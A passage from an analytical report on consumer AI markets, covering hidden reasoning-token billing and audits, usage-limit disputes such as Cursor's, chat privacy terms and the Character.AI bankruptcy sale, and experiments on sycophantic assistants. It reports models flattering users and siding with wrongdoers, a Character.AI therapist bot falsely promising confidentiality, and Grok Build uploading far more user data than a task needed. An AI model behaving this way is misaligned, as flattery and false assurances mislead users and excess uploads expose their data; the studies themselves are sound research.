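*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI and Google documentation that confirms this. It also shows a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens to produce a 326-token answer. The table shows the cost of 1,000 such requests at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, assuming 100-token questions.

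| Part of the bill | Tokens per request | Cost of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 100 | $0.20 |
| Hidden reasoning | 2,624 | $26.24 |
| Visible answer | 326 | $3.26 |
| Total | 3,050 | $29.70 |

A customer who counted only the visible text would expect to pay $3.46.

The hidden share can be even larger. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 to 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token on four OpenAI models. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7 percent of the cost of the benchmark runs it examined. Customers can often set a model to reason less, and the extra reasoning at high settings often improved accuracy only slightly.

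This makes the published rate a poor guide to the bill. The rate per token works like the hotel's room price, and the number of tokens like the extras. A model that charges $6 per million tokens and writes 5,000 tokens costs 3 cents, while one that charges $10 and writes 2,000 costs 2 cents. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine tasks. In 21.8 percent of the comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more to use, in one case 28 times more. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a count in which this happened in about a third of 336 comparisons. The cost of repeating the same request also varied substantially in that count.

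### Why customers can't check the count

Companies have grounds to hide a model's reasoning, which is long and messy and could help rivals copy the model or attackers get around safety measures. But a customer who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model wrote 2,624 hidden tokens or 1,500. Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to estimate the number, but less than a third of the estimates came within 25 percent of the true count.

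Companies that bill by the token can overcharge even for text the user can see. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the same word can also be split into four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a company could report four tokens and charge double. Its computing costs would stay the same, so the extra charge would all be profit.

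Competition can strengthen this incentive. Suppose an honest company charges $10 per million tokens, while a dishonest rival runs the same model, advertises $8 and reports 25 percent more tokens than the model wrote. Both collect the same amount for the same answer, but the rival looks cheaper. This advantage depends on customers choosing by the advertised rate, because anyone who ran the same job on both services would see that the bills were equal.

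One remedy is to make companies publish how likely the model was to choose each token, so that an odd split of the text into tokens looks suspicious. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the most profitable split that still looks plausible is computationally hard in general. But a company using a simple shortcut could overcharge by up to 11.2 percent on a small Llama model under the loosest plausibility test, and by 0.28 percent under the strictest. These gains came at settings that make a model's word choice unusually varied.

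Researchers have recommended charging by the character rather than by the token. If tokens average four characters, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters, and "Damascus" costs two-thousandths of a cent however the company splits it into tokens. In their tests, a company that switched kept the same average profit margin, though it lost money on a few answers, often ones in languages other than English. Charging by the character doesn't stop a company from making its model wordier, and it can't settle a dispute over hidden reasoning, because the customer can't see those characters to count them.

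### Auditing hidden reasoning

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit for reasoning text that the customer never sees. The company turns each reasoning token into a numerical fingerprint and gives an outside auditor a code computed from all the fingerprints. If the company later changed any fingerprint, the set would no longer match the code. The auditor then requests and checks a random sample. Because a company could still pad the reasoning with filler, small neural networks also test whether the sampled passages fit together and are relevant to the answer.

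The audit only works if the company cooperates. It caught up to 94.7 percent of cases on average when there were three fake tokens for every genuine one, but only 40.1 percent when a tenth of the tokens were fake. Padding the reasoning in the worked bill by a tenth would add $2.62 per 1,000 requests, and a single audit would probably miss it. One of the networks also rejected about 12 percent of genuine passages, partly because genuine reasoning includes steps that don't contribute to the answer.

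*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, from largely the same team, covers more ways to overcharge. An agent might make needless calls to other models or paid tools, and a company might secretly use a cheaper model than the one on the bill. The paper proposes that companies record each request in a sealed form that outside auditors can check. It doesn't test the whole system, but it reports that secure hardware for such checks can slow a service by less than 3 percent.

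Later work has improved on parts of this. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives auditors a statistical test that eventually detects any pattern of misreported tokens and rarely accuses an honest company. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that no audit can guarantee an honest count if its evidence comes from the company under audit. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a system of signed receipts that links each charge to a model call. The system adds less than a tenth of a second per request and rejected all 1,600 attempts to cheat it. Such a short delay is a weak excuse for not offering receipts, but their guarantee holds only if the evidence behind them is genuine.

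A company can also raise the bill by making its model write more, even if it counts every token correctly. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that needs no cooperation from the company. The tester sends each question twice, once with an added instruction that encourages a longer answer. This instruction lengthens a normal service's answers much more than those of a service that already pads them. The test flagged 7 of 15 services that resell access to GPT models.

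Chen and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove deliberate padding. All seven flagged services advertised newer GPT-5 models, while none of the four offering the older GPT-4o mini was flagged. The team calibrated the test on other companies' models, so the flags may partly reflect how newer GPT models respond. But two services offering the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, got different results, which the choice of model alone can't explain.

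### Paying for more reasoning than the task needs

Customers can get poor value even when a company counts tokens honestly and the reasoning is genuine. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model gets 70 percent of diagnoses right with little reasoning, which costs the company 25 cents, or 90 percent right with a lot of reasoning, which costs it $1. The company charges 25 percent more than its costs, and the customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. With little reasoning, the customer is $1.09 better off and the company earns 6 cents. With a lot of reasoning, the customer is 55 cents better off and the company earns 25 cents.

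The company's only rival can offer the customer a gain of at most 38 cents, so the company can choose the longer version without losing the sale. That choice costs the customer 54 cents and earns the company another 19 cents. A rival that offered a gain of 60 cents would force the company back to the shorter version. Competition can therefore limit this kind of waste, but only when the rival is nearly as good as the company.

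In experiments with open models, the waste reached 19 percent by the paper's measure. The proposed remedy is an auction in which companies bid a price and an expected quality for each task, and the customer pays according to how much better the winner is than the runner-up. This would remove the incentive to use more tokens than necessary, but someone would have to measure quality, which is easier for diagnoses with known answers than for advice.

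### Flat plans and changing limits

On a flat monthly plan, extra tokens cost the company money, so it has a reason to impose usage limits, which it can change without changing the price. If a $20 plan that used to cover 60 hours of work now covers 40, the price per hour has risen from 33 to 50 cents, but people comparing plans still see $20.

OpenAI removed a five-hour usage cap on its Work and Codex tools for ChatGPT Plus subscribers in summer 2026 and restored it in late August, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026). The same site's *‘A Real Lesson in How Not to Treat Your Customers’* (2026) quotes customers of Google's coding tool Antigravity who said Google had lowered their limits after they had paid. In *‘Comet Has Been Gutted’* (2026), a ChatGPT Pro subscriber found that "unlimited" image generation stopped after a few hundred images, and a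 customer of the search company Perplexity paid for a plan but received none of the promised credits.

The AI Downside is openly critical of AI and collects complaints from online forums, so its articles can't establish how common these problems are. They do show that a subscriber can read a plan's terms carefully and still not know how much usage the same fee will buy next month.

When a user reaches the usage limit, some plans stop or slow down, and the user loses time. Others keep going and charge for the excess, which is a textbook add-on. A spending cap makes these plans stop once the user has spent a set amount, but the user still can't tell whether the company has inflated the usage count.

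Automatic renewal creates a different hidden cost. A person who forgets a $20-a-month plan for six months pays $120 and uses no computing power, so the company keeps nearly all of it. With token billing, the same person would pay nothing. The charge appears on every card statement, but Balzer and Young's evidence suggests that people often overlook small repeated payments. Competition might return some of this money through lower monthly prices, but it gives companies little reason to remind their inactive subscribers to cancel.

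### The dispute over Cursor's prices

Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding program, included 500 fast requests a month in its $20 Pro plan until June 2025. On June 16, Anysphere replaced them with $20 of credit, which customers spent at the models' token rates, as TechBriefly's *Cursor AI coding tool apologizes for pricing changes* (2025) reports.

The new credit could run out quickly. Claude Opus 4, then one of the most expensive models, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, according to the technology site Dataconomy. A request that read 100,000 tokens of code and wrote 4,000 would cost $1.80, so $20 would pay for eleven such requests. The software developer Simon Willison suspected that Cursor had been losing money on skilled users who packed a lot of text into each of their 500 requests. These users are like the sophisticated hotel guests who take the cheap room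 and avoid the extras.

Willison thought the charges surprised many customers because they expected the service to cut them off at the limit, as it had before. Instead, it kept working and billed them for the excess. One team reported using up a $7,000 annual subscription in a day, according to *Cursor Faces Backlash Over Pro Plan Changes and Surprise Usage Charges*, and many customers said they were cancelling or moving to rivals such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

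Cursor responded fairly quickly. The company clarified its pricing page after 14 days, and after 18 it apologised and offered refunds for unexpected charges, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Addresses Pricing Confusion With Apology, Refunds, and New Transparency Measures*. One customer wrote in the company's *Pricing Megathread and Q&A* that they had come back after a refund because they now knew what the service cost and could plan for it. Another disputed the company's statement that customers could return to the old plan.

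Within three weeks, the complaints had led Cursor to correct some of the bills and start disclosing the charge that had surprised users. In terms of the add-on model, Cursor had begun to reveal the charge but hadn't reduced it. It didn't bring back the old price, which may be reasonable, since a company that buys models by the token can't supply unlimited use for $20.

Charges can also be wrong by accident. The team behind Amazon's coding tool Kiro found that a bug had counted some tasks as several requests. It fixed the bug, reset customers' limits and promised refunds. Customers had noticed the sudden rise in usage, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

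### What switching has corrected

The AI Downside's *‘I Just Feel Ripped Off’* (2026) reports that a year after the apology, Cursor's customers were complaining again, this time because it was ending an "unlimited" option. In October 2026, the plan-comparison site TokenPlans reviewed recent forum discussions in *The allowance wall* and found that talk of cancelling was most common for plans that give customers a dollar allowance to spend at token rates on expensive models. One subscriber to Cursor's $200 plan said a single small task had used about 21 percent of the monthly quota. The same basic allowance arrangement had caused the 2025 dispute, and a year of complaints and cancellations had not removed it.

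Some customers do switch, such as the programmers quoted in The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) who had left Claude or Cursor for Codex or the Chinese company DeepSeek. But customers can compare only what they know about. A comparison site can list monthly prices and current allowances, but the list goes out of date whenever a company changes a limit. A new subscriber may learn what an allowance is worth only by using it up. TechRadar's *'I'm already down 25% in seven minutes!'* takes its title from one ChatGPT Plus user's experience.

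Business customers are in a stronger position because they can track what each job costs. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that rising bills led companies to limit their use of AI and look for cheaper models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its most capable model. This is clear evidence that competition can lower a price that large customers watch, although changes in published rates don't show how much the cost of a finished task fell.

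Without auditing hidden token counts, a business can still put pressure on providers that pad them. If it processes the same 500 invoices through two services, a provider that pads its count by half will look expensive, and the business can leave without learning why the bill is higher. Padding of 2 or 3 percent would be much harder to spot among the normal variation between runs. The business also has to compare more than the bills, because *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that companies hosting the same open models often charge similar prices but differ widely in speed.

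A person on a $20 plan rarely has 500 identical jobs to compare, and would gain less from comparing them. Small software teams fall in between, since they may pay business-sized bills without anyone whose job is to watch them. When large customers push down the token rate, these smaller buyers benefit too. That pressure helps a consumer less when their monthly allowance shrinks, because large customers who pay by the token have no reason to monitor that allowance.

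## What assistants do with conversation data and what users know about it

Business customers also get better terms for their data than individuals do. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' conversations unless they opt in, but it may train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Paying for ChatGPT Plus doesn't change the default for individuals, as *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) points out.

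Training on a conversation means using it as an example for a later model to learn from. Companies also decide how long to keep the conversation (data retention), whether staff or contractors may read it, and whether it helps choose ads. A user who switches off one of these uses may leave the others on.

### Current terms for individual users

The table compares five assistants. It draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Microsoft's privacy page for Copilot. The row for Meta AI comes from *User Privacy and Large Language Models* by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), a Stanford study of policies from May 2025.

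| Assistant | Can users opt out of training? | How long the company keeps an ordinary chat | Chats it can keep for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Chats no longer linked to an account, and those OpenAI needs for security or legal reasons |
| Gemini | Yes | 18 months, unless the user changes the period | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read |
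| Claude | Yes | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years for chats the user lets Anthropic train on, and 2 years for chats its safety systems flag |
| Copilot | Yes | 18 months, unless the user deletes it sooner | Not stated |
| Meta AI | No clear way to do so | As long as Meta needs it | No fixed limit |

Opting out of training can mean losing chat history. Gemini users can keep new chats out of training by turning off the Keep Activity setting, but Google then keeps those chats for only 72 hours. Microsoft and Anthropic let users refuse training and keep their history. In the add-on model, losing the history makes the charge harder to avoid on Gemini, so fewer informed users would avoid it.

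Human review is harder to avoid than training. If a woman asks Gemini about a lump and a reviewer reads the chat before she deletes it, Google can keep the reviewed copy for up to three years. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but the text may still identify her. Turning off Keep Activity stops reviewers from using future chats to improve Google's services, although they may still read some for safety reasons.

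Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can also override a user's privacy settings. Anthropic keeps data linked to such feedback for five years, and *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* notes that this applies even to users who have opted out of training. When a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google also collects up to 24 hours of recent chats and may use them to improve its models. Users could avoid this by not clicking, but only if they knew about it.

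The companies differ more over advertising. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users if this changes. Microsoft may use Copilot chats for advertising even after users opt out of training, and they have to turn off ad personalisation in a separate setting. OpenAI's US policy of September 2026 allows targeted ads for Free and Go users, according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

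OpenAI also receives information from outside the chat. PPC Land (2026) reports that the company's April 2026 policy was the first to state that advertisers send it data about people's purchases. OpenAI may also send identifiers, such as email addresses, to other advertising platforms to check whether its own ads there are working. askhoma's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, a repost of a WIRED article, describes a test in which this tracking was on by default in two free accounts and off in two paid ones. The test covered only four accounts, but it suggests that a paid plan can protect some aspects of privacy even when it doesn't change the training default.

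### Audits of privacy policies

King and colleagues examined what an ordinary person could find out about six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy, following its links, and opening new accounts to find any other documents that users would see. Team members coded the documents by hand against a list of practices drawn mainly from Californian privacy law, and a second member reviewed each person's coding.

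All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because it comes from a notice in the chatbot, and Amazon's written policies didn't mention training. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training.

Companies often left important terms out of their main policy. OpenAI, for example, spread them across six documents. This counts as shrouding, because a company could state on one page, at almost no expense, whether it trains on conversations by default, how long it stores them and whether it uses them for advertising.

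This kind of audit can show what companies permit themselves to do, but not what they actually do. A company whose policy is that it "may" train on uploaded files could be training on all of them or none.

The terms also change often. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) collected 74 versions of the privacy policies of 11 companies in five countries, along with 115 supporting documents, up to August 2025. It counted 3,463 sentence-level edits between consecutive versions, an average of about 55 per revision if each company had a single series of policies. A user who read all the terms when signing up could be badly out of date a year later.

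### How the terms have changed

Anthropic used to have the most protective training default of the six companies. Until September 2025, it trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in, with exceptions such as feedback. In August 2025, it began asking existing users in a pop-up window whether it could train on their new and resumed chats (Anthropic, 2025). After October 8, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. For those who agreed, Anthropic extended storage from 30 days to five years.

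Anthropic describes this as the user's choice, while Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes it as training by default unless users opt out. The pop-up at least showed the question to people who would never have opened a privacy policy. But someone in a hurry may accept whatever the pop-up offers, so its design probably mattered as much as the policy.

Some retention periods have shortened or stayed the same. Anthropic now keeps feedback for five years, down from ten in 2024. Google already had its three-year rule for reviewed chats and its 72-hour rule in November 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic now promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days, and xAI promises the same for Grok's Private Chat.

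However, the six companies' training defaults converged towards using more data. By November 2024 Microsoft was training on consumer data from Copilot, Bing and MSN in some countries, according to Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024), and Anthropic's change removed the last opt-in default in the group. Competition may have contributed, since a company that trains on less data than its rivals risks having a worse model. But King and colleagues note that developers had already taken as much English text from the web as they could, so even a company with no rivals might have turned to its users' chats.

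#### Storage under a court order

In 2025 a court order prevented OpenAI from keeping its promise to delete chats. *The New York Times* was suing the company and wanted it to preserve conversations that might serve as evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and ordinary API customers, and included chats they had deleted. It exempted Enterprise customers, and API customers whose contracts said that OpenAI would never store their data.

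The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI still held some chats dated April to September. It said only a small legal and security team could access them. This account comes from OpenAI, a party to the lawsuit, but it shows that a company may be unable to keep a promise to delete chats even if it intends to. However, a court can't order a company to hand over past chats that it never stored.

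#### Chats as a source for advertising

Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose ads and other content on its platforms. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for hiking boots on Instagram. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to show ads. It introduced the change in "most regions".

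Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* compared the old and new policy texts and confirmed the change. The new text also covers what other people tell Meta AI about a user, which is the data externality discussed earlier.

### Can a company sell its users' chats?

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many users confided in them. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and put the service up for sale. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the sale covered private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors.

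The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million, and the proposed agreement neither required it to keep the existing privacy protections nor limited what it could do with the data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

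The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data and that state law prohibited the sale. The company argued that its privacy policy allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). ConductAtlas reproduces a clause of the policy that says the company may disclose information as part of a merger or a sale of assets.

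The two sides therefore disagree about what counts as selling data. On December 2 the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of more than $32 million. It said this was not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner would keep running the service and users would keep their characters and chat histories. But a buyer that runs the service can also train on the chats or sell them later, unless the terms of the sale or the law prevent it. In early November, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) had reported that a draft contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had requested.

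The winning bid excludes data from under-18 accounts. The states had asked to leave out children's conversations, so their pressure may well have helped. The court has also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale, according to a statement from North Carolina's attorney general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The judge still has to approve the deal, and a hearing is due on December 7 and 8.

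The bid comes to about $1.70 for each remaining American account, and also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. A bankrupt company can't bargain hard, so the price is a poor guide to what chats are worth to a healthy company. Still, the buyer may have paid much less for these conversations than many users would have paid to keep them private.

Reputation does little to protect users when a company is closing or changing hands, because the company has few future customers to lose by selling private chats and its managers' duty is to raise money for creditors. Inside Privacy describes a case from before AI assistants, in which the online shop Toysmart tried in 2000 to sell a database of 250,000 customers after promising never to share their information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, sued to stop the sale.

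### What users know and would pay

In a survey of American chatbot users, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82 percent considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. Most objections were to sharing the data without informed consent or without removing personal details, and respondents were generally unwilling to trade their data for personalised features.

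Users know less about what happens to the data. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of chatbots in group chats on services such as WhatsApp and Discord. Many participants underestimated what the bots could read, which included deleted messages. Those who understood this well, and so count as sophisticated rather than naive users, usually kept using the bots anyway because they found them useful.

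An assistant can also directly mislead people about privacy. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI bot posing as a therapist said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

Some leaks become known only through technical tests. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that a July 2026 test of Grok Build, a coding tool from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, found that it had uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Musk promised to delete all the data that users had uploaded. Customers can measure what leaves their computers, but they can't verify that the company has deleted it.

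#### Putting a price on privacy

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) estimated what users would pay for better terms. It asked participants to choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and features, and inferred the value of each feature from their choices.

| Feature | Average value per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
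| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

People valued avoiding human review at $9.45 a month for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. They minded training much less, but companies' most prominent privacy switch usually controls training. A rival that advertised "we don't train on your chats" would be promising the feature people valued least of the three.

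The figure for sponsored answers is about $78 a year, while OpenAI was earning roughly $1 per user from ads. The comparison is rough because participants weren't spending their own money, a sponsored answer is more intrusive than a labelled ad below the answer, and OpenAI's average includes people in poorer countries, who would probably pay less. But even a tenth of the stated value would exceed OpenAI's ad income per user, so a rival could, in principle, profit by offering users a better deal.

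Price limits how many customers such a rival could attract. Participants gave it as the main reason for 38 percent of their choices, enough to deter many people from paying for a private plan when a free one is available. The rival would also have to remind customers about human review to sell them protection from it, and the reminder may make them more guarded with any assistant, as with the social networks discussed earlier.

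Some users who would prefer to opt out of training may leave the default in place. Opting out is worth about $36 a year to the average participant, and on ChatGPT it is free and takes a few clicks. If all users knew this and trusted the setting, a majority might well opt out. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft explain how to opt out on their policy pages but don't report how many users have done so.

The survey offers indirect evidence about whether telling people a company's training policy would lead them to protect their data. Out of five data-protection tools, people who knew the policy used about 0.3 more on average than people who didn't. That difference was twice as large as the one linked to having an employer that restricts AI use. But people who worry about privacy are more likely both to use these tools and to look up the policy, so telling everyone about it might have a smaller effect.

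### Reasons for using and keeping chats

Companies say conversations make their models better. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives the example of colloquial phrases and local references, which a model can learn from real chats. Everyone who uses the improved model benefits, including people who refused to share. One person's chats make almost no difference to the model, so an informed user has little reason to contribute, even if all users would be better off if everyone did. This is an argument for training on chats by default, provided opting out is easy and people know about it.

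Safety monitoring also requires storing conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a harmful request, hoping one will work. Each may look harmless alone, so the company needs to examine them together. Since June 9, 2026, it has kept prompts and answers for its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose agreements said it would store nothing. By default, its staff can't read these conversations, and a log records every time a reviewer gains access.

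Those business customers are among the most sophisticated buyers in the market, but they had to accept storage to use the strongest models. Competition for large customers had produced the zero-storage agreements, but it didn't preserve them in full once Anthropic decided the models were too dangerous to run without monitoring.

Of the reasons for keeping conversation data, memory is the easiest for users to judge. An assistant that remembers a user's nut allergy can suggest safer recipes next month. To do this, the company has to store the information for that user, but it doesn't have to use it for human review, training or advertising. Similarly, needing conversations for 30 days of safety monitoring isn't a reason to store them for five years, so each use needs its own justification.

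### What data-protection law has changed

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Google's notice gives "legitimate interests" as the basis for using chats to improve its models, and consent as the basis for some features, such as Memory. A company that relies on legitimate interests can use the data without asking first, but people may object. xAI tells European users that they can object to training in their settings. The law therefore lets users of both companies' assistants opt out of training, but has not made training opt-in.

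It may have done more to limit other uses. After the order to preserve ChatGPT conversations ended, OpenAI said it no longer had to keep any from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, while it continued to hold some from elsewhere.

California's privacy law gives people the right to see their data, delete it and stop companies from selling it, but it doesn't ban collecting it. It also requires companies to publish their data practices, and King and colleagues audited these disclosures. The law firm Spencer Fane argues that a bankruptcy sale might not override this law or the GDPR, so a buyer of chats could still face legal action over how it uses them.

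Opting out usually affects only future training. Anthropic says that a chat it has already used will remain in models that have finished training, even if the user later deletes it. American regulators have a stronger remedy. King and colleagues cite three cases in which the FTC made companies delete both the personal data and the algorithms built with it. As of 2025, the FTC had not taken such action against any large developer of language models.

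## Experiments on flattery: what users choose and what competing models learn

If users prefer assistants that flatter them, competition gives companies a reason to supply flattery. Two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether they do. In one, people rated a flattering assistant more highly and were more eager to use it again, although it left them less willing to make up after a quarrel. In the other, an ordinary assistant moved people away from their first inclinations even though it flattered them, and a more flattering version was slightly less popular.

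### Assistants that take sides in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models approve of what a user has done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average. When given statements about harmful acts, such as lying about having sent some documents, the models approved 47 percent of the time, counting only replies that clearly took a side.

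Three experiments followed, with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint with the same title that they instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

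The table shows how people who got the affirming version differed from people who got the condemning one.

| What participants reported | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the advice | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the assistant again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

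The effects on judgement were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels, but the effect on their wish to come back was just as large. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75 percent of those given the condemning advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those given the affirming advice.

Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a person had written the reply. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their view of the quarrel about as much as a reply they thought a person had written. A warm, chatty tone made no significant difference to their view. Labelling the advice as AI-written or making it sound more machine-like would therefore probably do little to reduce the harm.

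Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because the feature that harms users also brings them back. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that a company would lose some users if its assistant condemned them, but few companies, if any, would sell such an assistant. It would be more useful to know whether a company would lose users by offering an assistant that was fair to both sides, and the experiments didn't include one. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval.

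### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared having an AI assistant with having none. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, most of them for real money. In one, a participant had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers doubled the amount sent, but the stranger had a 10 percent chance of getting nothing. Other tasks included investing in a fund, forecasting a firm's earnings and working out a tax bill.

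Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a little or a lot. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, chat with an ordinary assistant for about three minutes, or chat with one given an extra instruction to make them feel confident about their leaning.

The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic. It was more flattering than critical in all thirty tasks, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. For the version with the extra instruction, that share was 77 percent.

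To measure the effect on decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who started out leaning in opposite directions:

polarisation = average choice of people leaning towards more − average choice of people leaning towards less

They measured this gap in standard deviations, which show how widely people's choices in a task normally vary. The gap was 1.03 when participants decided alone. The ordinary assistant narrowed it by 0.216, or about a fifth, by lowering the first group's choices by 0.113 and raising the second group's by 0.103. The more sycophantic assistant narrowed it by only 0.033, too little to distinguish from no effect.

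Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, to forecast the result, and 82.3 percent predicted that a sycophantic assistant would widen the gap. Only six predicted both that it would narrow the gap and that more sycophancy would weaken this effect. The forecasts were about a slightly different measure, which used how sure people were of their choices instead of the yes-or-no choices themselves. On that measure the gap narrowed by 0.134, less than it did for yes-or-no choices but still the opposite of what most experts predicted.

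The likely explanation is that the assistant told people things they hadn't thought of. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the participant's leaning. For example, someone inclined to send a stranger most of the $3 may have overlooked the chance of losing it. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary assistant also made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Extra time to think can't be the main reason, because chats with the more sycophantic assistant had the same time limits but little effect.

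### Why both results can hold

Both studies found that more flattery pushes people towards the view they started with. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the gap between the two groups was about 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic assistant than with the ordinary one. The studies seem to conflict because Conlon and Schwardmann also measured what people would have decided alone, and Cheng and colleagues did not.

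The published percentages for real conflicts imply that people rated how right they had been at about 5.2 out of 7 after talking to the affirming assistant and 4.2 after talking to the condemning one. The experiment can't show which assistant caused most of this difference, because it didn't measure how people would have answered without talking to either. If they would have said 5, most of the difference came from the condemning assistant making them doubt themselves. If they would have said 4.3, most of it came from the affirming assistant.

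Tappin makes a broader version of this objection in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* To find out whether assistants harm people, researchers should compare using them with what people would otherwise do. After a quarrel, people would often talk to a spouse or a friend, who may take their side at least as readily as an AI does. Cheng and colleagues report that models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists.

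Tappin also describes a study in which 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced people's loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with a stranger online. Watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts did not help. The chatbot therefore seems useful to someone who would otherwise have watched videos, but unnecessary to someone who would have talked to a person.

This objection weakens claims about harm more than claims about incentives. Whether the café owner is worse off for asking an assistant depends on whether the alternative was a sceptical accountant or an enthusiastic brother. But a company deciding how to train its assistant competes largely with other assistants, so comparing two versions of an assistant is the right way to test the company's incentives, as long as it might plausibly sell both.

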